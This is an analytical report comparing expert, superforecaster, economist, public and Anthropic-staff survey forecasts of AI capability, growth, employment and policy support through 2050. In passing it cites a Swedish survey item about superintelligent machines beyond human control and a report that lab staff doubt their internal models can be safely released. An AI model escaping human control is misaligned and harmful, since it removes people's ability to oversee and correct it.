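In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first wave, about how AI would compare with past technologies by 2040. It used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which Silver modelled on the earthquake scale, so each step up stands for a much larger effect than the one before. Level 10, a "technology of the epoch", is for events like the rise of humans. Respondents divided 100% among levels 5 to 10, and the institute calculated each person's average level.

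| Average level forecast for 2040, same respondents | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 in nine months, because the experts raised their forecasts and the public hardly did. Superforecasters raised theirs the most. In 2025 their forecasts were about halfway between those of the other two groups, and by 2026 they were nearly as high as the experts'. In the first wave, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade, like credit cards. By the eighth wave, the largest group (43%) put it one level higher, with electricity. Since superforecasters have good forecasting records and no obvious stake in AI, their shift is some evidence that the experts were right to raise their forecasts.

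These changes are small, and they are on a scale that can't be measured objectively. Across all groups, 74% of people who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

The same wave asked about software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of about an hour and a half. The three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026: 3.4 hours for the median expert, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, the superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

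These two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. The groups expected the figure to double, or slightly more than double, in the eight months left of 2026. Reaching eight hours would then take less than one and a half further doublings, or about a year at the same pace. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow, but the public, which allowed more than ten years, expected it almost to stop. The comparison is rough, because each group's median person may differ from one question to the next. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year.

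The institute defined AGI as a system on sale to customers that outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047.

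The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of coming by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 overall. The median expert put the 75% point at 2065, so the year of even odds overall falls somewhere in the late 2050s. The institute learned from the earlier dispute and asked here for a probability instead of a share of the vote, but the answer still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Its published highlights give no AGI forecast for the public.

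The gap between experts and the public varied with the human ability they were asked about. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public expected AI to make Americans better at solving problems over 20 years, while 58.3% and 36.9% expected it to make them better at making difficult decisions. About two thirds of both groups expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with only 50.9% of superforecasters. As in Pew's surveys, experts were less optimistic about matters on which their expertise gives them no special insight.

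### Waves 9 and 10: harm and benefit

Two further waves followed in the summer of 2026, one on risks and one on benefits. In the risk wave, respondents estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

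This is compatible with Pew's surveys, even though the public was the group that expected harm there. People who expect AI to improve slowly have less reason to expect it to crash a power grid, but their worries about jobs, or about whether AI is good for the country, don't depend on such a disaster. The experts expected larger effects from AI, both good and bad.

In the benefits wave, respondents made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 500,000 if it was rapid. For US life expectancy in 2100, the expert forecasts were 85 and 95 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the public and the superforecasters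 also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but predicted a smaller difference between the two scenarios than the experts did.

At least part of the expectations gap would remain even if everyone agreed on how fast AI would improve. When told to assume rapid improvement, the public still expected AI to change medicine less than experts did. Superforecasters were also cautious, which suggests that the public's lower expectations don't come only from ignorance. Many forecasters wrote that weak health systems and poverty keep these diseases deadly, and better drugs alone would not fix those problems.

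The groups largely agreed about happiness. People around the world rated their lives 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and the median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI was assumed to progress.

### Older surveys that point the other way

LEAP's results suggest that the public now makes more cautious forecasts than experts do, whereas eight years earlier the public was the bolder group. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 US adults about *high-level machine intelligence*, which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human can today. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

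Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers using the method that an earlier team had applied to a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the machines arriving by 2026 for the public and by 2061 for the researchers. Another study they cite also found a gap, with readers of a news article about AI putting the date at 2039 and AI experts at 2061. In Zhang and Dafoe's own sample, people with degrees in computer science or engineering expected the machines somewhat later than other people did.

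The 54% figure is much less precise than it sounds. The other figures in Zhang and Dafoe's summary, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 88%, match the midpoints of the answer bands they used elsewhere in the survey, but 54% matches the average answer instead. Zhang and Dafoe state that they replaced each "don't know" with the average before calculating their statistics, so the median respondent had probably declined to guess. The people who did guess must have divided fairly evenly around 54%, so the finding still holds.

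The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) produced different results again. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 replied. Respondents first said whether a development would happen at all, and only those who said yes chose a period for it.

| Swedish adults, 2024 | Will never happen | Within 10 years |
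|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 17% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 59% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 60% | 20% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 66% | 10% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 72% | 13% |

Almost three quarters of Swedes thought AI would never do every type of job as well as people. In 2018, the typical American thought AI would more likely than not reach a similar-sounding level of ability within ten years.

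More Swedish respondents expected machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%), which suggests that they did not take "all jobs" as a question about technical ability. A machine capable of escaping human control could presumably do an accountant's work. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs that they want a human to do, such as comforting a patient or leading a funeral.

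### Why the direction flips

Experts have raised their expectations of AI more than the public has, which accounts for the widening gap within LEAP but not for the reversal since 2018. LEAP's experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact three times as much as its public respondents did. Researchers' even-odds date for machines that outperform humans at every task also moved closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. But 2047 is still 21 years later than the date the public gave in 2018, so if the public had kept that view, it would still expect such machines sooner than researchers do.

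Differences in definition probably explain more of the gap. The researchers in 2016 were asked a stricter question, when machines would be better than *all* humans at all tasks, while Zhang and Dafoe asked their respondents about the median human at *almost* all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this mattered much, because a gap of 35 years seemed too large for wording to produce, and because the public also gave early dates in a 2017 pilot survey that they say used the researchers' definition.

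Neither reason looks strong now. In the 2023 survey described in the first section, two wordings of a similar idea produced forecasts of 2047 and 2116. The definition Zhang and Dafoe print for their pilot concerns computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is closer to their own loose definition than to the researchers' strict one. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their Swedish question resembles the wording that produced 2116, and suggest it may have made their respondents more sceptical.

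Vague questions also leave people with nothing to start from. Americans asked in 2018 for the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" had no current figure to look at, and many people answer near 50% when they don't know. For a distant and difficult event, 50% is a bold forecast, and the researchers were well below it. LEAP's respondents usually see today's figure first. If that figure is 2% of work hours or 0.27% of ride-hailing trips, a person who doesn't know will stay near it and so give a cautious forecast. If this explanation is right, the public falls back on a default answer in both surveys, and the direction of the gap depends on whether that default is above or below the experts' view. This would also explain why the public gave a higher forecast than the experts on the rapid-progress question, for which LEAP offered no current figure. It fits the Technological Richter Scale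 less well, since an even spread over levels 5 to 10 averages 7.5 and the public's average was below that.

The option to answer "never" also matters. Zhang and Dafoe asked for a probability at 10, 20 and 50 years, so sceptics could express doubt only by giving three low numbers. The Swedish respondents could reject the idea with one tick, and most did. We can't know whether Americans would have done the same in 2018. Many of them may have had no date in mind until a pollster asked for one. If so, both surveys could be accurate records of what people said without showing that anyone had changed their mind.

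## Economists and the public forecast growth, work and policy

Most of LEAP's questions concern what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Karger and colleagues, some of whom also run LEAP, studied what people expect would then happen to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts for 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They also asked which of six policies the United States should adopt. The group that wants the largest government programmes does not expect the largest changes.

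### Three versions of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be like at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if an AI system had it reliably and cost no more than a human professional.

In the *slow* scenario, AI is a useful assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves a hard scientific problem. It can complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Some household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people.

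In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff, and draft novels that a mainstream publisher would release after ordinary editing. Self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

The *rapid* scenario is much like LEAP's, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. AI also does the work of paralegals and bookkeepers at least as well as they do, and runs a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do the housework in any home in the world and fix the plumbing.

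LEAP originally asked what share of a panel would choose each scenario. Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice.

| Average probability for 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

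The groups gave similar answers, but the question may have made them more similar by including LEAP's preliminary averages: 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' average for the moderate scenario is almost the same as LEAP's. LEAP's averages were also expected vote shares, whereas respondents had to give the probability that each scenario would win the vote. Someone certain that the vote would split 30, 48 and 22 should have given the moderate scenario 100%, since it would win. Few respondents are likely to have reasoned this way, and most probably thought the question simply asked how likely each scenario was.

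### Growth, work and wealth

For each economic measure, respondents gave an *unconditional* forecast, based on everything they believed about the future, and then one conditional on each of three scenarios. If a person's answers are consistent, the unconditional forecast is roughly the average of the other three, weighted by the probabilities they gave the scenarios. The median economist expected annual growth up to 2030 to be 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting those figures by the economists' probabilities gives just under 2.5%, close to their median unconditional forecast of 2.5%.

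Economists expect AI to improve a great deal but growth to stay close to its recent 2.4%, because they think faster AI progress would add only a little growth. Even an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would typically raise her growth forecast by less than a percentage point. In their written reasons, economists most often pointed to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips.

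The *labour force participation rate* is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, leaving out the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. *Wealth concentration* here means the share of national wealth that the richest 10% of households own, which was 71.2% in 2023.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
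|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| ... if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| ... if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| ... if rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
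| ... if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2030 | 73.2% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| ... if rapid | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| ... if rapid | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The public's unconditional forecasts are close to the economists'. If AI progress is rapid, the public expects more growth by mid-century than economists do, and expects fewer people to leave the labour force. The second finding is surprising because most of the public told Pew they expect fewer jobs. Part of the explanation is that participation counts people who are looking for work, so lay-offs would lower it only when people gave up looking. Respondents also saw a chart of past values, which probably kept their answers near today's figure, as in LEAP.

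The economists' growth forecasts are near trend but higher than most official ones. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% forecast for 2025–29 with nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and other institutions, and only the White House budget office's was higher. The economists' forecast for labour force participation in 2050 is much further from the official one. They expect 58.3%, while the Congressional Budget Office, which takes the ageing population into account, projects about 62%.

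If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect the country to be very different from today's, though with precedents. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than growth of 2.5% would. Karger and colleagues note that the richest tenth last owned 80% of US wealth in 1939, and that annual labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. To estimate how much of the fall in participation is due to AI, they subtract the economists' 2050 forecast under rapid progress (55.0%) from their forecast under slow progress (59.2%), a difference of about 10 million people. This estimate is rough because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

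Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 even under rapid progress, and the AI experts expected 8%. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

### What the experts disagree about

Two economists who forecast growth of 2% and 4% may disagree either about how fast AI will improve or about how that improvement will affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham reviewed published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that forecasters disagreed mostly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this with a *variance decomposition*, which divides the spread of a set of forecasts according to its causes.

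For several measures, respondents gave the values they thought the outcome had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below, both unconditionally and under rapid progress. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each set of answers. Respondents did not give these values for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers used each person's other answers to work out one combined "not rapid" forecast. They then pooled everyone's forecasts and divided the spread into four parts.

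| Share of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, given a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the economy, given the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

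Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about how AI would affect the economy. The same is true of the AI experts, the superforecasters and the public.

Karger and colleagues explain their method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it does not. The other gives it a 10% chance, and expects 6% and 2.4%. For this pair, disagreement about the odds accounts for about 11% of the spread, and disagreement about the economy for about 3%. The odds matter here because both forecasters expect rapid progress to raise growth sharply.

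The economists think rapid AI progress would add about a percentage point to growth. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only one point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes a growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Their disagreement about its likelihood would become important if they came to expect 8% growth from rapid progress.

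The calculation may understate disagreement about AI because each scenario combines software, science, creative work and robots. Two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may picture different capabilities, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

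A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open, which makes the result for 2050 less reliable than the result for 2030. An economist who expects only 50% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 may be thinking of what AI will learn to do after 2030, but the calculation treats this as a belief about the economy, not about AI's progress. This may partly explain why disagreement "about the economy" accounts for 12% of the spread in participation forecasts for 2030 but 40% for 2050.

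Experts disagreed widely among themselves. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more a year by mid-century, and another quarter expected 3.1% or less. Few economists forecast participation close to their group's median of 55% for 2050. Those who thought rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% by 2030 (about a quarter of them) had a median of 46.6%, and the rest had a median of 58%. Profession mattered less than this disagreement, since the medians of the economists, AI experts and superforecasters were within one point of each other, while the two groups of economists were more than 11 points apart.

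### Who answered, and when

The data on the public are weaker than the data on economists. The 401 public respondents came from a paid survey platform, and Karger and colleagues did not weight their answers to match the population. Nearly two thirds were aged 25 to 44, compared with about a third of American adults. The researchers say the results for every group except the economists describe only the people who answered.

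The survey was also long, taking eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours, while members of the public received a flat $30, which the researchers later raised to $40. For eight hours of work, that is $5 an hour or less. Prizes went to the best written reasons, not the most accurate forecasts.

Many of the public's answers were inconsistent. One of the three scenarios has to happen, so a person's unconditional forecast should fall within the range of their three conditional ones. The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters whose forecasts broke this rule and invited them to revise, but did not contact the public. They then dropped the forecasts that still broke it. The public's participation figures in the table come from 226 of the 401 people, and the economists' from 60 of 69. Putting the dropped answers back hardly changes the medians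 (the public's forecast for mid-century growth under rapid progress would be 5.0% instead of 4.5%). Still, with so many inconsistent answers, the questions were probably too hard for the public, or there were too many of them.

In February 2026, LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the longer study, while the public's figure was nearly the same, at 20% compared with 19%. Either economists' opinions had shifted over the winter or LEAP's economists were more impressed by AI to begin with, and the comparison can't show which. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were much the same as those in the longer study, as one would expect if economists' beliefs about AI's speed have little influence on their views of its effects.

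AI has also improved since the fieldwork ended. In the slow scenario, AI completes half of all eight-hour software jobs by the end of 2030. After METR's three-hour result in May 2026, that looks easy to reach, at least for software.

### Six policies

Karger and colleagues described six policies, each with a way to pay for it, and asked whether the United States should adopt them.

- *Retraining* gives people who leave jobs in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for courses.
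- *Expanded unemployment insurance* pays people who lose such jobs 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months.
- A *"Manhattan Project" for AI* spends about $120 billion a year on faster AI development.
- *Universal basic income* gives every adult citizen $1,000 a month and requires a 15% value-added tax.
- A *compute tax* charges heavy AI users for their electricity and sends the money to consumers.
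- A *job guarantee* offers any adult a federally funded job with benefits at $15 an hour or more, and requires a 0.5% value-added tax.

| Support adoption | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
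| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The public likes the targeted measures as much as economists do, and both groups like retraining most, but the public also wants the broad measures. The largest gap by far is between economists and everyone else over the job guarantee. AI experts were more than twice as likely as economists to support it. Economists were the only group with a majority for the $120 billion AI programme, so they do not object to spending on principle.

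Economists rejected the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise participation in 2030 more than any other policy would, by one point, or by two if AI progress is rapid. In their written objections, they said that the government would be bad at finding useful work and that the scheme would draw people away from more productive jobs. The median economist expected it to add nothing to growth. Economists expected basic income to lower participation by two points, because some people would stop working.

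None of the groups expected these policies to become law soon. Economists gave retraining a 10% chance of adoption by the end of 2026 and the job guarantee less than 1%. The public's estimates were higher, at 20% and 10%. In a blog post on the study, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report, according to which most economists still see little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but have begun to take the possibility seriously and worry that policymakers are not ready.

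### Modest forecasts and large programmes

The public's forecasts for growth and work are similar to the economists' and, where they differ, mostly more optimistic. But members of the public were four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee.

The simplest explanation is that people were not thinking about AI. The descriptions of basic income and the job guarantee did not mention it, and Karger and colleagues did not ask respondents to assume any scenario when stating their support. Someone who earns $12 an hour without health insurance has reason to want a federal job at $15 with benefits, whatever happens to technology. Such workers are probably more common among people who answer long surveys for $30 than among economists. If this is right, much of the policy gap reflects an old disagreement about the welfare state rather than different views about AI.

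The public also expected the programmes to do more good and less harm. It thought the job guarantee would raise participation by two percentage points even without rapid progress, and that basic income would lower it by one point, half the economists' figure. The public may have overlooked the cost. The researchers' numbers imply that a 0.5% value-added tax would raise about $86 billion a year, enough to pay roughly 2.7 million full-time workers $15 an hour, before benefits. A two-point rise in participation would mean about 5.5 million more people. Economists are trained to look for that kind of shortfall, although few of the objections the researchers quote mention it.

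A person can also reasonably expect participation to hardly change by 2030 and still want a safety net in case it collapses. But this cannot explain why the public and economists differ. Economists gave rapid progress a probability only four percentage points lower than the public did, and they expected it to drive more people out of the labour force than the public did. On their own forecasts, economists have at least as much reason to want a safety net.

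The groups may differ on when to act. Some economists wrote that retraining and similar schemes could not keep up if machines improved faster than people could learn. That would justify larger measures in that scenario, but not necessarily today. Many respondents in every group thought rapid progress would itself make new safety nets more likely, and some thought basic income would become inevitable. People who believe this can oppose a programme now and expect to vote for it later, while those who doubt the government would act in time have a reason to want it in place beforehand.

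## One's own job: US workers and the staff of an AI company

A worker may want a job guarantee because she expects to lose her own job, or because she expects other people to lose theirs. Karger and colleagues asked about the national economy, so their survey can't distinguish between these reasons. Sacher and colleagues asked people about their own work as well. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions.

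### Similar views of today, different views of 2030

Sacher and colleagues asked when AI would match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They asked only about technical ability, not about whether companies would use AI for the task. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now but differed widely about 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report and its appendix, gives several of the figures below.

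| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of one's own work hours that AI could do by 2030 (average, people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of one's own work by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
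| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that the answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Some of the gap in what people expect for their own work comes from differences between jobs. A nurse who answers 20% and a software engineer who answers 80% may both be right, because AI can't bathe a patient. But these differences can't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the company's economic model, counts about 62% of US workers as knowledge workers. If the survey had the same mix, and everyone else expected AI to do none of their work, the knowledge workers would have to average 45% to bring the overall figure to 28%. That is still far below the staff's 75%.

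### How five answers become a growth rate

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row; respondents did not forecast them. They used a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) had published a month earlier. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI can help a person do a task faster, take the task over or leave it alone, and it can also create new tasks.

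Each respondent's answers supply five inputs:

- *Capability*: which tasks AI can do.
- *Adoption*: how much people use it for them.
- *Autonomy*: how much of that work AI does by itself.
- *Time savings*: how much faster people work with its help.
- *Adjustment*: how long a displaced worker takes to find a new job.

Sacher and colleagues ran the model on each respondent's answers to get that person's implied growth rate, then took the median for each group.

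The inputs reinforce one another, as a simplified example shows. Suppose people use AI for 40 of every 100 hours of work. If it halves the time those tasks take, the same work needs 80 hours, and output per hour rises by 25%. If it cuts the time to a quarter, the work needs 70 hours, and output per hour rises by 43%. Now suppose people use AI for 80 of the 100 hours. Halving the time raises output per hour by 67%, and cutting it to a quarter raises it by 150%. Someone who is more optimistic than another person on both questions will forecast much higher growth, even if neither difference looks large.

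Time savings contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1% implied growth. That is a little surprising, since the groups disagree so strongly about Nobel-level discoveries. It also means that much of the gap depends on something people can already observe. Most of Anthropic's staff say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, and about one in four adults who use AI at work say the same. These are people's own estimates, and nobody timed the tasks.

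The typical member of the public is not sceptical on this measure. If the typical respondent is right, the economy will be about 10% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, according to Anthropic's guide. But the 5.4% growth rate is well above the public's forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues, which were 2.4% a year for 2025–29 and 3.5% with rapid AI progress. Recent growth figures probably held those forecasts down. People may also not add up what their beliefs about tasks would mean for a whole country, or the model may overstate the growth that modest beliefs imply.

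The staff's figure is harder to accept. At 17.1% a year, an economy doubles in about four and a half years. Growth reaches 15% in the model's "extreme" scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll, one of those reviewers, and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, slightly less than the median staff member's answers imply for 2030.

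Other reviewers thought the model might be too cautious, because it may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. It also leaves out highly capable robots, recessions and government responses. The staff's 17.1% is best read as a measure of the gap between the two groups, and it is weak evidence about what the economy will do.

### The same link to unemployment

In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, a newsletter article on the report, describes the two fitted lines as almost parallel. Each extra tenth of their work that people expect AI to do goes with about the same rise in expected unemployment, whether or not they work at Anthropic.

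Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups probably differ in how much of AI's ability they have experienced, not in how they think the labour market works. If that is right, letting the public use better AI might close much of the gap, while arguing with them about economics would do little.

The parallel lines could have a simpler cause. Some people choose high numbers on every question, and some are pessimistic about anything to do with AI. Either habit would link the two answers even if respondents had no theory of the labour market. People might also reason in the other direction, concluding from what they have read about mass lay-offs that their own jobs must be exposed. Even if the two groups do share a theory, it could be wrong. Several reviewers of Anthropic's model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

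DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automatically generated news brief and so a weak source, reports that the public expects 8% unemployment in 2030 and the staff expect over 12%. The model produces about 5% when given the typical respondent's answers. If the 8% figure is correct, people expect higher unemployment than their own beliefs about AI would suggest. They may be thinking of a recession, which the model excludes, or they may be more pessimistic about the country than about the tasks they know.

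### An opt-in panel and an interested staff

Morning Consult, a polling firm, recruited the public sample from an online opt-in panel, so adults who don't use the internet could not take part. Sacher and colleagues weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and household income, but acknowledge that this may not correct every difference. As with LEAP's paid online sample, the true gap may be wider.

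The treatment of "don't know" answers shifts the results in the same direction. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. The growth calculation required a complete set of answers about 2030. Half the public sample had answered about 2027 instead, and only about 60% of the other half (3,259 people) answered everything. The median of 5.4% therefore covers only people who gave an opinion on every question.

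The public results changed little when Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September. The median implied growth rate was 5.6%, and the largest change was a rise from 39% to 44% in the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030.

The staff's answers are harder to interpret than the workers' because the staff have a large financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company has filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. It filed by late October, about two months after the survey. Employees who own shares would profit from the growth their answers imply.

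Yet self-interest doesn't explain the answers very well. Someone promoting their employer would presumably not say that unemployment will rise further than the public fears, though people who build AI can also find it flattering to believe that it is dangerously powerful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Axios reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released.

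The staff have also seen unusually heavy use of AI. Parekh estimates that a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory can use about 31 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A customer who exhausts a $200-a-month plan gets about 3 million over the same period. According to Zhou's summary of a companion report, AI agents at Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as the staff by August 2026, and Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted.

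The main question is whether other workplaces will have the same experience or Anthropic is a special case. Peter McCrory, a co-author of the study, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, according to DoNews. If so, ordinary workers should report time savings like the staff's by early 2028, and their expectations should rise to match. But software is among the things AI does best, and Anthropic's engineers can reorganize their work around AI without approval from a hospital board or an insurer. The staff's expectations may therefore be accurate for their own work but not for other people's.

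That risk is greater because Anthropic ran the staff survey, built the model and published the results. Two of the five authors are university professors, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia, but Korinek also sits on the company's economic advisory council. The economists who reviewed the model were not endorsing its conclusions. Sacher and colleagues state that the staff's answers are not company plans or official forecasts, and they published their methods in an appendix. A survey of staff at several AI companies, run by someone else, would be more convincing.

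### Other people's jobs before one's own

Years before chatbots were widely used, people expected automation to reach other workers first. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, 65% of Americans thought that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work then done by humans, but 80% of workers thought their own job would still exist in much the same form. If workers answered the first question as other adults did, at least 45% of them held both views.

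People still expect AI to affect jobs in general more than their own. In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, but two months later only 5% of workers told Sacher and colleagues that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own job. Fortune reports that people in Anthropic's public survey worried increasingly about younger generations and entry-level jobs, which for most adults are other people's jobs. These surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2016.

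Workers can consistently expect unemployment to rise and expect to keep their own jobs. If unemployment rises to 8%, the great majority of workers will still have jobs, and most of those who expected to keep theirs will have been right. To tell whether people are too optimistic about their own jobs, a researcher would have to ask them about the risk to others in the same occupation.

There is still good reason to suspect some optimism. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, college students on average thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes, including being fired from a job. That can't be true of the group as a whole. A worker who believes that AI will replace the average accountant, and that she is better than the average accountant, may be making the same error.

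The other main explanation is that people know things about their own work that outsiders overlook. A stranger may think paperwork is much of a nurse's job, but the nurse knows how much of the day she spends drawing blood and calming relatives. If this explanation is right, a worker's estimate is accurate for her own job and too high for everyone else's.

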